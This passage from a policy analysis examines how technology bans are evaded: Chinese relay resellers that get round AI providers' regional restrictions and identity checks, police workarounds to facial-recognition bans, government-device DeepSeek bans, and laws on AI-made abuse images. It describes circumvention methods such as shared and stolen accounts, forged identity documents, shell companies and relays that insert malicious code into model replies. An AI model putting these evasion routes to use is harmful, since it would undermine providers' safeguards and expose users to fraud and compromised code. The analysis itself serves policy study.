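The restrictions are also easy to evade for abstracts, because a scientist writes only a few a year and can polish one in an evening with a VPN or a colleague's account. Evasion is much harder for someone who needs the tool every working day. The study covers only scientists, who may be better than most people at finding workarounds, and it misses those who used ChatGPT for other tasks but wrote their own abstracts. It is strong evidence that the restrictions failed to keep ChatGPT out of Chinese laboratories, but weak evidence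 about the general public.

### A division of labour

Programmers need AI every day, and many in China buy it from resellers who run relays, which have a Chinese name meaning "transfer station". Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and don't need a VPN or a foreign bank card.

Qian describes a supply chain in which almost everyone does only one or two jobs. Some merchants collect accounts in bulk, and others supply the telephone numbers and payment cards needed to open them. The relay operator buys accounts from these merchants, spreads customers' requests across the accounts and replaces any that the provider closes. The customers include students, professors, software companies and smaller resellers who sell through online marketplaces. If Anthropic closes one relay's accounts, the merchants and customers remain, and a replacement can be running within hours.

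One operator told China Newsweek that starting a relay costs only 2,000 to 5,000 yuan ($280 to $700) because free software handles billing and customer accounts (*这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？*, 2026). The magazine also mentions a factory worker who set one up by following a tutorial and was soon taking in at least 1,000 yuan on an average day.

Relays commonly charge one yuan for tokens that would cost a dollar from the provider, which is about 14 per cent of the official price. Qian found prices of 10 per cent and even 5 per cent. Operators have several ways to sell so far below the provider's price:

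- They use free trial credit and discounts meant for new customers, companies or universities.
- They divide one flat-rate subscription among many people. If 40 customers share a $200 monthly plan, it costs the operator $5 for each.
- Some buy accounts that criminals opened with stolen cards, though nobody knows how common this is.
- Some secretly replace the model the customer has paid for with a cheaper one.
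- Some may sell their customers' questions and the model's answers.

Qian cites an audit of 17 relays by researchers at CISPA, a German computer security institute, who found that customers were sometimes given a different model from the one advertised. A model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a medical test, while the real Gemini 2.5 scored 84 per cent. Customers with simple requests may never notice the difference.

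Some operators also inflate the bill by recording two or three times as many tokens as the customer used, according to *AI中转站的生死一梦*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体). A relay that advertises 10 per cent of the official price but triples the token count is charging 30 per cent.

It is harder to establish whether operators sell their customers' data. Records of skilled programmers working with a leading model are valuable for training another one, and several Chinese developers told Qian that operators make their real profit by selling them. She could not verify this, but she did find public collections of Claude's answers whose origin nobody had explained.

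Some relays are dangerous. Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told China Newsweek that her group had tested more than 400 relays. Nine inserted malicious code into the model's replies, and one broke into a researcher's cryptocurrency wallet. A programmer who lets an AI assistant run commands automatically could lose control of the computer.

A relay can make a banned service cheaper than it is for a legal customer, whereas a VPN adds to the price. Suppose a programmer would use $200 worth of tokens a month at official prices. A relay charging 10 per cent of that saves $180, so the ban leaves the programmer better off unless bad answers, lost deposits and stolen code cost more than the saving. The relay's low price depends on access to free, shared or stolen accounts, and would rise if providers cut off that access.

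### Counting the relays

In September 2026 the American security company Team Cymru published the first large count of relays. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company's researchers scanned the internet over eight days and confirmed 10,867 relays, and that the total later grew to more than 80,000. Almost all of the first 10,867 ran one of two free programs from the same developer.

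These relays were spread over 457 hosting networks, and no company hosted more than about 11 per cent of them. The Great Firewall's operators would therefore have to find and block the relays one by one, or block large hosting companies along with all their other customers.

The number of users can't be inferred from the number of relays, because some Chinese developers run a private relay for themselves to avoid the risks of a commercial one, while a large reseller may have thousands of customers. Many relays are short-lived, so the total of 80,000 may include some that had closed before the researchers finished their search.

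Team Cymru looked more closely at 304 relays hosted in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, or about 13 for each relay. At that average, all 80,000 relays would have connections from about a million addresses, though the 304 may not be typical. The number of users may also differ from the number of addresses, because one address can serve a whole office and one person can use several.

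Those addresses sent about 14 terabytes to the relays and received 7. That is about 650 megabytes a day for each address, far more than anyone would use by typing questions. The traffic probably comes from coding assistants, which resend large parts of a project to the model with each request.

American officials suspect that foreign models are also used for distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in early 2026 that three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, few enough to look like ordinary use.

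Team Cymru could not read the requests, so its evidence does not show how much relay traffic is used to collect answers for training models. Seventeen relays sent 58 times as much data to Anthropic as they received from it. Markovic reports that such volumes could come from large-scale automated querying. But a company collecting answers to train a model would often want long answers to short questions, so this ratio fits coding assistants at least as well.

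### Ownership rules and identity checks

Anthropic tried to close these routes in September 2025 by barring any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported country, wherever the organisation itself is located. Before then, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore could open an account as a Singaporean customer.

Large companies reportedly gained access by other means. Ant Group, the owner of Alipay, had access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, "through workarounds", according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, also names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and describes access through foreign entities and cloud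 services. Anthropic responded in July 2026 by stepping up detection.

By October resellers had begun setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States, which signed business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) relays this from the South Korean newspaper *Chosun*, which drew partly on the American technology outlet The Information. A provider can enforce an ownership rule only as far as it knows who owns its customers, which shell companies are meant to hide.

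In April 2026, Anthropic also began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Such checks reportedly shut out many Russian users in November, but they affect a relay's customers much less, because Anthropic checks the person who opened the account and the customers never deal with Anthropic.

The relay operator does need somebody to pass the identity check. Qian reports that suppliers use forged documents and AI-generated faces, or pay people in poorer countries to verify themselves. Criminals may later use these people's identities to take out loans or open bank accounts. Identity checks make each account more expensive, which should raise the relays' prices, but there are no good figures on how much.

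The checks are also selective. Qian says she used Claude in mainland China through a VPN server in Singapore without being asked for a document. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and she suspects that some of these users were in China. Provider statistics can therefore show no users in a country because they are counted in another.

Relays also make dangerous use harder to trace, because closing a relay's account does not identify the person who made a harmful request. Qian argues that a terrorist could hide among a relay's other customers. Anthropic would know more about its Chinese users if it sold to them directly, but it would also supply the companies it wants to keep out.

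### Warnings to users, police action against operators

The Chinese authorities have enforced the registration rules against resellers since at least 2024. In the south-western city of Chongqing, the local branch of the internet regulator summoned a small studio that ran more than ten websites and ordered it to cut off access to ChatGPT immediately. *China cracks down on unauthorised ChatGPT access on the mainland* also reports that the operators of a writing website, a games website and a legal advice service were punished for failing to censor illegal content from undisclosed AI services.

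On 8 June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, warned in a public notice that relays may store private data, substitute weaker models, plant malicious code or send state secrets abroad (text in 王, 2026, *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记*). It told users to choose authorised services, remove sensitive details from their requests and change their passwords regularly.

The notice was surprisingly mild. It described relays as cheap, convenient services that filled a gap in the market, listed access to restricted foreign models among their features, and announced no penalty for users. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the ministry distinguished between legitimate and unreliable operators.

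Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told China Newsweek that a business can register and resell Chinese models under contract, but that there is no fully lawful way to resell Claude or GPT. An operator who wants to obey the law would therefore have to stop selling Claude and GPT, the models most customers want.

Operators also risk prison. In May 2026 an operator called "Guapi" announced that Shanghai police had held him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models. He was out on bail, had repaid his earnings and expected a conviction. Shao said bypassing a provider's technical protection could count as breaking into a computer system. She thought a medium-sized operator with more than 10,000 users and monthly sales of 500,000 yuan could face three to seven years in prison.

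In August 钛媒体 reported that police and internet regulators had stepped up enforcement during 2026, closing relays and taking criminal measures against some of their operators. One operator deleted all his accounts after police took another away for questioning. People in the business estimated that 60 to 70 per cent of the relays that could be found online had disappeared in the three months after May.

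Some of this fall would have happened without the campaign, because relays disappear quickly anyway. According to the same article, a security team revisited a group of relay websites after six months and found more than 70 per cent of them gone. If relays close at a steady rate and 30 per cent survive six months, about 55 per cent (√0.3) survive three months, so 45 per cent would close in that time without a campaign. On these figures, police action and fear of it account for perhaps 15 to 25 percentage points of the fall. The effect could be larger if the team's six months overlapped with the campaign.

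Some of the missing relays had only changed their web address, and others may have moved to private chat groups. Team Cymru was still finding thousands of relays in late August. In October IANS cited a report that six of the 30 companies in one Beijing office building were reselling AI access. The arrests made running a relay riskier, but customers could still find a supplier.

### Companion apps disappear in a month

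The government got much faster results from domestic technology companies. In July 2026 a new rule led ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw their AI companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that users grieved for the characters they had lost, and that some suspected the government wanted to raise the birth rate.

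All three companies are based in China, and each earns far more from its other businesses than from companion apps, so none had much reason to resist. Relay operators rent a server abroad and have invested a few thousand yuan, so the threat of closure deters them much less.

The withdrawal covers only these firms' services. A former user could still try a foreign companion service through a VPN, or run a local model and tell it to play the same character. There are no figures on how many did. Users attached to a particular character had an unusually strong reason to look for a replacement, but the companies held the characters and the characters' stored memories of past conversations, which a new service could not easily restore.

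### How much Beijing wants to stop developers

Qian wrote in spring 2026 that the Chinese government was not "especially motivated" to keep its developers from American models. The police action that became public soon afterwards seems to contradict her, but the choice of targets partly supports her, since neither the case against "Guapi" nor Shao's warning about long sentences involved a customer. The case concerned how "Guapi" obtained access, and the warning concerned the methods operators use to get round providers' protection.

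The internet regulator also appears to prioritize other kinds of AI misuse over relays. In September, 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reported that the regulator's campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.6 million items and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps. The published examples included fake disaster footage, impersonation of celebrities, pornographic chatbots and crude AI versions of classic novels. None of them concerned a relay, although the security ministry had mentioned this campaign in its June warning.

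The government has a reason not to enforce its rules strictly, because Chinese software companies want American models, which are better at coding, and would lose some productivity without them. Most of the public doesn't need these models because it can use registered Chinese chatbots, so a relay that serves programmers does little to weaken the government's control over what ordinary people read.

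Payments are the best evidence that the state has not tried its hardest. Relay customers commonly pay through Alipay or WeChat, which belong to companies under Beijing's control. Resellers advertise on Chinese marketplaces, some of them using code words such as "smart conversation credit", so the marketplaces evidently remove at least some open advertisements. But the government could order the payment companies to look for relay customers as well as sellers. Both apps require users to register under their real names, so the police could get a list of buyers without breaking any encryption.

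## Bans inside public bodies: police, government offices and schools

A government has much more control over AI use by its own employees than by the public. It knows who they are, owns the computers they work on, keeps their emails and can discipline them. Schools have similar control over pupils during lessons. Bans of this kind should work well by the rule in the first section, because the chance of being caught and the penalty can both be high. American cities have tested this since 2019 by forbidding their police to use facial recognition. Officers got round some of these bans by emailing a colleague in another town and asking them to run the search.

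### What San Francisco forbids

Facial recognition software uses AI to measure a face in a photograph and compare it with a database of faces, such as police mugshots or pictures from social media. It returns possible matches, and a person decides whether any of them is right. In an investigation for the *Washington Post*, MacMillan (2024) reported that the technology had played a role in the wrongful arrests of at least seven Americans, six of them Black. By then, Vermont and 21 cities and counties had voted to ban police from using it.

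San Francisco was the first city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. Its Administrative Code makes it unlawful for a department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition on city-issued equipment, or information obtained from it. A department may keep a device with built-in facial recognition if it cannot delete the feature and does not use it. Many phones unlock by scanning the owner's face, so without this exception the city would have struggled to issue phones to its staff.

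Another exception lets a department use results it did not request if it records them in its annual surveillance report.

The enforcement clause is weak. The committee draft in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) lets anyone affected by a violation seek a court order against the city if the city hasn't corrected the problem within 30 days of being notified. They can recover their legal costs if they win. The clause sets no fine and no penalty for the officer responsible. The Berkeley Municipal Code gives Berkeley 90 days to correct a violation of its surveillance rules.

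Court orders work against a continuing violation, such as a camera that the police refuse to switch off. But a facial recognition search is over in minutes, and when somebody discovers it months later, the department can correct little except its training.

### Searches by email

The San Francisco Police Department (2023) told the city's supervisors that two officers had made four requests for searches since the ban took effect in July 2019. The officers sent suspects' pictures to a fusion centre, where several law enforcement agencies share intelligence, and once to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match.

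Ignorance of the law explains only some of these requests. The department held its first training session on the ordinance in September 2020, 14 months after the law took effect and almost four months after one officer made the first two requests. In January 2021 it sent every officer a bulletin stating that, with very narrow exceptions, they could not lawfully use facial recognition results from other agencies. The other officer still made two requests that June.

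A police spokesman told MacMillan that the requests had broken the ordinance but that the department had faced no consequences from the city. He would not say whether it had disciplined either officer. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors noted the requests and the department's promise of better training in a resolution.

Austin's police went further. The Texas city's 2020 ban covers both the technology and "information obtained" from it. It allows exceptions for imminent danger if the city manager approves them. But MacMillan found that between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, at least six times to ask for searches. Leander officers supplied results in at least seven other cases, though it was unclear whether anyone had asked for them. Austin police appear to have identified some suspects this way, and at least two of them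 were later awaiting trial.

Leander had a contract with Clearview AI, a company whose database contains billions of pictures taken from websites. Clearview forbids customers from sharing their access with other agencies, and in 2023 it told them it would restrict a feature for exporting results. The Leander officer who ran most of the searches could still copy the pictures into an email.

The emails left a record, as expected in a large organisation (see the first section). Reporters obtained some of them through public records requests, so Austin could have found them by searching its own servers. The city evidently had no routine check that caught them. An officer could therefore get a search with almost no difficulty and little apparent risk of punishment.

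Even so, the bans probably reduced searches. Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police* reports that Minneapolis officers used their county's system 237 times in the five years before that city's ban, or about 47 times a year. Austin has more than twice as many residents, but the 13 known searches for Austin come to about eight a year. Austin's real total may be higher, and the two forces may have differed before the bans, but a gap this large suggests that many Austin officers obeyed the ban.

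### Loopholes in the wording

Some cities' laws explicitly allow police to use facial recognition results from outside sources. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still use results from other agencies or private businesses. The table compares three of these cities with three that tried to limit outside searches.

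| City | Rule on searches by others |
|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | The ban does not affect databases and technology that another government body runs |
| Madison, Wisconsin | Police say they may use results from businesses |
| Easthampton, Massachusetts | Police say they may use results from other law enforcement agencies, but not from businesses |
| San Francisco | Police may not request a search, but may use an unrequested result if they log it |
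| Austin | Police may not use information from the technology without approval for an emergency |
| Minneapolis | Police may not use a partner agency's system or ask the agency to search for them |

Before voting for the bill under protest, Pittsburgh councillor Ricky Burgess told colleagues that it was "simply for window dressing", because the city's police already used facial recognition through the state.

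People can also disagree about what a ban forbids. The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, said officers could use facial recognition results from other agencies and businesses. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied that the city's law forbade officers to spend any resources on the technology, including staff time.

San Francisco's exception for unrequested results is harder to close. In 2020 the city's police circulated a picture of a man suspected of firing a gun and asked other agencies to help identify him. The regional fusion centre ran the picture through facial recognition and sent back a name. The police said their officers had already recognised the man. But the centre's director told The Markup that the centre runs a search whenever it receives an identification request, so an officer who knows this can get a search without mentioning facial recognition.

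Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told MacMillan that he had seen evidence of police commonly using such bulletins as a workaround. The police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". The police emails could not show who was right, because a bulletin sent in the hope of a facial recognition search looks the same as any other.

Minneapolis closed the most obvious gap by banning requests as well as use. Portland, Oregon, also barred shops, hotels and other private places open to the public from using the technology, which should reduce the tips that police receive from businesses. But Austin's officers still obtained searches even though its wording was also fairly strict.

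A suspect has the strongest reason to complain about a forbidden facial recognition search, but often never learns of it. Police treat a match as a lead and rarely mention it in their reports, and prosecutors in most places do not have to disclose it. When the ACLU of Wisconsin asked Milwaukee's police for records, it learned after five months that the department did not track requests for facial recognition in individual investigations. Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026) reports that a search of the city's email found the phrase "facial recognition" in 196,688 messages from 2020 to 2025.

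The ACLU then asked about 16 cases that the department itself had presented to city commissions. In a handful of them, the police reports did not mention facial recognition. Cities could make their bans much easier to enforce by requiring officers to record every search in the case file and give that record to the defence. Defence lawyers would then look for violations, and the city would not need an inspector.

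### New Orleans and the private cameras

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020, but in July 2022 its council voted 4–2 to allow it for violent crimes, according to POLICE Magazine (2022). Officers had to send a still image to a state centre in Baton Rouge, where at least two examiners had to agree on a match. The department also had to report its searches to the council. Investigators complained that the process took too long, and records given to the council showed only one arrest from facial recognition since October 2022.

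From early 2023 officers had a much faster source, Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde. It had more than 200 facial recognition cameras on bars and other buildings. The cameras continuously compared passers-by with a list of wanted people and sent each possible match, with the person's location, to an app on officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) found that the system had played a role in dozens of arrests, including those of at least four people charged only with nonviolent crimes. The police included none of these cases in their reports to the council.

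Some officials argued that this broke no rule. The city did not own the cameras or pay Project NOLA, and the district attorney, Jason Williams, compared an alert to a tip from a neighbour looking out of her window. That comparison does not hold when police request the search. In one case, a detective investigating a stolen phone sent Lagarde pictures of the suspect and asked for help finding him. Lagarde used facial recognition to identify a man, and a few days later the cameras spotted him and alerted police. The Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local group that supports the system, says the ordinance forbids police to solicit alerts from outside providers.

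The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025, after a captain raised concerns and the *Post* began asking for records. Her order stopped the app, but Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts, and Lagarde said they passed on suspects' locations by telephone, text and email.

Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that Lagarde was also still sending matches to the state police and federal agencies, which the city's ordinance does not bind. Kirkpatrick asked the council to loosen the rules, but the sponsor of a proposal to do so withdrew it in August 2025.

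### Repeals and exemptions

Other governments have also relaxed their bans. Virginia ended its ban on local police use of facial recognition a year after approving it, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022). Rising crime and lobbying by technology companies had turned politicians against the restrictions.

San Francisco voters weakened the city's surveillance law in March 2024 by approving Proposition E. Police can now use a new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy on it to the supervisors, and can keep using it unless the supervisors reject the policy. The measure also provides for exempting police drones and public safety cameras from the surveillance chapter, which contains the facial recognition ban. According to SFist (2024), police may therefore use drones equipped with facial recognition.

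Private lawsuits, the main outside check on the city, could also become harder to bring. 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025) describes a 2024 suit by Secure Justice, a nonprofit that monitors police surveillance, over the outside searches and other alleged violations. In autumn 2025 Matt Dorsey, a city supervisor, proposed that the city stop paying the legal costs of people who win suits under the law. The Voice of San Francisco reports that he called the suits baseless and costly, and that two civil liberties groups had already lost an earlier case. The enforcement clause gives successful plaintiffs a court order but no damages, so few people could afford to sue if they also had to pay their lawyers.

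In July 2026 the supervisors voted 7–4 for a 362-page revision of the city's laws. The revision cut audits of surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years (Mission Local (2026)), so violations could now go unnoticed for longer.

Milwaukee's police chief, Jeffrey Norman, banned facial recognition by internal directive in February 2026, less than a day after a crowded public hearing. He can discipline officers who disobey a directive, which makes the ban easier to enforce than San Francisco's ordinance. But he can withdraw it at any time, and his department said the ban would last only until it had finished writing a policy.

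### DeepSeek on official devices

Governments can control the apps on official phones more directly than they can control emails to another police force. In early 2025, while Italy's regulator was trying to stop the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from serving anyone in the country, Taiwan, Australia, several South Korean ministries and American states such as Texas and New York banned it from their own offices. The Czech government did the same in July.

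A government department normally enrols each phone and laptop in management software before giving it to an employee. Administrators can then control which apps the employee can install, remove a forbidden app remotely and block DeepSeek's web addresses. If the device sends all its traffic through the department's network, the block also works at the employee's home. Employees without administrator rights usually cannot install a VPN or the software for running a local model. The department can therefore block most of the ways the public could get around a national ban.

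Employees can still use their own phones. A civil servant who wants DeepSeek to summarise a document can photograph it and upload the picture, and the department's software will not record the upload. Departments can ban personal phones from the most secure rooms, but they can hardly ban them from every office. Providing a permitted chatbot on work computers is easier, since most employees would then have little reason to use a banned one on their phones.

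Australia's order covered DeepSeek's products, apps and web services, but a department might still buy software in which another company runs DeepSeek's open weights. This gap matters mainly if the government fears that the model itself writes insecure code or repeats Chinese propaganda.

### Rules for contractors

Governments can use procurement rules to restrict AI models built into the products that they and their contractors buy or use. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. According to the news site The Record, the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of such models, and warned that removing the models later would take years.

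The government could make each contractor certify that it uses no Chinese model. Contractors would have good reason to take this seriously, because under American law a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss. But many would not know whether they use a Chinese model. Their programmers might use a coding tool without knowing which model produced its suggestions, and the tool's maker could change the model in an update. Each contractor would therefore need a similar promise from its suppliers.

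The New Orleans police show how equipment can escape such rules. In 2018 Congress banned federal agencies from using products made by Dahua, a Chinese camera company, and since 2020 recipients of federal money have been barred from spending it on those products. The Washington Post found that some New Orleans officers viewed Project NOLA's footage through a Dahua app on their phones and police workstations. Kirkpatrick said she did not know who had made the app. The department had received tens of millions of dollars in federal funds, but the city paid Project NOLA nothing, so the officers may not have broken the spending rule.

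### Norway's rule for schools

In June 2026 Norway announced restrictions on generative AI in elementary schools that the South China Morning Post called a near ban (*Norway enacts near AI ban for junior school pupils*, 2026). From late August, children aged 6 to 13 may not use such tools in school, and those aged 14 to 16 may use them only under a teacher's supervision (Stan, *Norway is banning generative AI in elementary schools starting this autumn*, 2026). Older students are to learn to use AI in preparation for further study and work.

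The government asked its education directorate to issue national recommendations, according to Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen*, so "ban" is too strong a word. Schools and pupils face no penalty for ignoring recommendations. The recommendations also allow exceptions for pupils who need AI tools for particular reasons, and the education minister asked the directorate to consider uses such as language teaching.

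The Norwegian government mainly worries that children will skip steps in learning to read, write and calculate. One in four pupils in Norway reads below the minimum level that the OECD considers necessary for further education and work. Sørbø and Elster (2026), in *Støre vil ha KI ut av barneskolen*, say the aim is to shield the youngest pupils from using AI themselves in their schoolwork, so teachers could apparently still use it to prepare lessons.

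Schools should find the rule fairly easy to apply in class. Norwegian municipalities run most schools and can block chatbots on the laptops and tablets they issue, much as a ministry blocks DeepSeek. Norway's 2024 smartphone restrictions also help, because a pupil without a phone has only the school's device to use.

Homework is much harder to control. A child can use a parent's computer or a family subscription, and some parents will see no harm in it. Teachers could run homework through an AI detector, but even a good one would wrongly flag a lot of honest work. In a class of 20 honest pupils who each hand in one piece of writing a week, a detector with a 3 per cent false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 23 pieces in a 38-week school year (20 × 38 × 0.03). Teachers can avoid the problem by having pupils do important written work in class.

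## Banned models on private computers: AI-made sexual images

A ministry or school can remove a banned AI tool from the devices it owns. Police don't have that control over private computers, which can run image models without an internet connection. Many countries have still made it a crime to create sexual images of children with AI, and some also punish making fake sexual images of adults. Police have caught offenders who worked on their own computers, usually because the offender sent, sold or showed the images to somebody.

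### What the law forbids

British law has covered realistic computer-made images of child abuse since the 1990s. Making, sharing and possessing them are crimes, even if no real child appears in them. But until 2026 people could legally own an AI model adapted to produce such images. The government explained in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that offenders were training ordinary image models on abuse material, or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the resulting models to each other.

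The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a "thing", such as a program, file or online service, made or adapted for creating these images. Accused people have a defence if they prove that they had no reason to suspect what it was, or that they were sent it unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. According to the BBC's *AI-generated child sex abuse images targeted with new laws*, the Home Office expected Britain to be the first country with such an offence.

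The offence depends on the purpose for which somebody made or adapted the model. It doesn't cover an ordinary image model, and the government has promised not to criminalise AI developers.

Other new laws deal with "nudification" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. The table shows which of these laws apply to a person who never shares anything.

| Law | Does it cover private conduct at home? | Maximum prison term | Status in early December 2026 |
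|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI-made child abuse images | Yes, making and possession | 10 years for making | In force |
| Britain: AI tools made to produce such images | Yes, including possession | 5 years | Passed in April 2026, start date unclear |
| England and Wales: fake intimate images of adults | Yes, making or requesting them | Set by magistrates' limits | In force since 6 February 2026 |
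| England and Wales: nudification tools | Only making or adapting a tool | 3 years | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| South Korea: sexual deepfakes of adults | Yes, making, possession and viewing | 7 years for making, 3 for possession | In force |
| European Union: AI systems that lack safeguards against such images | No, it binds companies that sell or supply them | None | In force since 2 December 2026 |

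The start date of the British possession offence is unclear because ministers are bringing the Act into force in stages. In late August, the official text still listed the offence as not in force. But in October a government spokesperson said the authorities had already banned such models, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), summarising a *Guardian* report. Under the Act's commencement rules, Scotland and Northern Ireland choose their own dates.

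The nudification offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* applies to anyone who supplies a tool that a reasonable person would consider meant for creating fake intimate images, but it does not cover possession of the tool. A supplier has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without the pictured person's consent. A customer who creates such an image of an adult without consent commits a separate offence, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought into force.

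South Korea goes furthest against private users. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026) describes its law as one of the most comprehensive because it punishes people for merely watching a sexual deepfake. The European Union regulates only supply. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) explains that providers may not put an AI system on the market without adequate safeguards against creating such material.

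The US Constitution limits what the government can forbid in people's homes. The Supreme Court ruled in *Stanley v. Georgia* in 1969 that people may possess obscene material there. It later let states punish possession of child pornography, because producing it harms real children. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin applied the 1969 ruling to obscene AI images of children who did not exist. He dismissed the charge of possessing them but kept the charges of producing and distributing them. Prosecutors appealed. The judge's reasoning doesn't protect images of real children, but it could prevent a possession ban from covering everything a home model can produce.

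### How police find people who work offline

The Wisconsin defendant ran an image model on his own computer. According to prosecutors, police learned of him because he sent images to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram, which reported him to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Investigators then found more than 13,000 AI-made images on his devices. Instagram could not have seen anything he did on the computer until he used its service to contact someone.

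Selling images also exposes offenders to detection. A man from Bolton, in northern England, turned photographs of real children into abuse images and took commissions in online chat rooms, earning about £5,000 in 18 months. One of the people he offered his work to was an undercover police officer. In October 2024 a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

Police can catch customers in the same way. In November 2024 Danish police arrested a man who ran a website that sold access to AI-made abuse images for a small online payment. By February 2025 police in 19 countries had identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 people. Europol, the EU's police agency, did not explain how investigators identified them all, but payment and login records would be an obvious source. In November 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance announced a partnership with a British charity, the Internet Watch Foundation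 (IWF), to help identify people who buy and sell abuse material on its platform.

Victims are the other main source of cases, especially in schools, where the person who made a fake image often shows it to classmates. South Korean police caught 963 suspects in deepfake sex crime cases in the seven months to March 2025, including 669 teenagers. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for British police, warns that offenders can create, share and delete such evidence very quickly, and advises officers to secure devices, screenshots and account details early.

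A search of one suspect's computer can reveal offences that nobody reported. The British police keep a database of millions of known abuse images, and software can check a device for them in about 15 seconds. Under the new Act, border officers who reasonably suspect that a device contains such material can make the traveller unlock it. In trials, officers examined 44 devices with the owners' consent, and about 31 of them (70 per cent) produced useful intelligence. Only a third of that intelligence, perhaps from ten devices, was relevant to protecting children. The government's factsheet does not describe how officers chose the travellers, so these rates cannot be applied to the public.

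This scan detects only images already in the database, so it would miss a newly generated picture, although the person who made it may also have older abuse images that match. If a traveller refuses to unlock a device, officers can seize it for a full examination. This takes longer but can find new images and, in principle, the model that made them.

Courts can also ban a convicted person from using AI. In 2024 a British court barred a man convicted of making indecent images of children from using AI image generators for five years unless the police gave permission. Such an order is easier to enforce than a general ban because the police already know the person's name and address and have a reason to check.

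### What the image counts measure

The IWF searches for child abuse material online and works to have it removed. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-made still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. That is 40 per cent more in half the time, so the monthly rate was 2.8 times as high as in 2025. The IWF also found 3,443 AI-made videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385 per cent, which means it had found 13 the year before.

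AI-made material is still a small part of the total. The IWF received 491 reports containing realistic AI-made abuse material in 2025, up from 193 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). That was about one in 635 of the 311,610 reports of all kinds it confirmed that year.

None of these figures measures how many people use a model to make illegal images. The IWF notes in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that one creator may generate a large set showing the same child. The count can rise by 1,000 if that person posts 1,000 images, but images that stay on the computer are not counted. A charity that searches harder will also find more images, even if offending has not changed.

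American figures can also be a poor measure of how often people use AI to make abuse images. Bloomberg reported that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received more than a million reports linked to AI in 2025. The great majority came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data gathered to train AI models. Those reports were not evidence that anyone had used AI to make an image.

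Reports by victims come closer to measuring harm. In the first half of 2026, British under-18s sent a helpline 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been altered without AI, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Many victims never report an image or do not know it exists.

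It is too early to judge Britain's new offences by any of these counts. The nudification offence took effect two days before the end of June, and the Home Office did not publish its guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), until October.

### Action against sites, app stores and payment firms

Most nudification services run on remote servers, and many of their customers would not know how to run a model at home. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, studied 85 nudification websites in 2025 and found that together they averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. Many relied on large American technology companies for hosting or customer logins.

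Lawsuits have closed some of these sites. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites that had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By the middle of 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. After Australia's online safety regulator formally warned a British company, the company withdrew nudification services from the country, where they had received about 100,000 visits a month. People in California or Australia could still reach a geoblocked site through a VPN.

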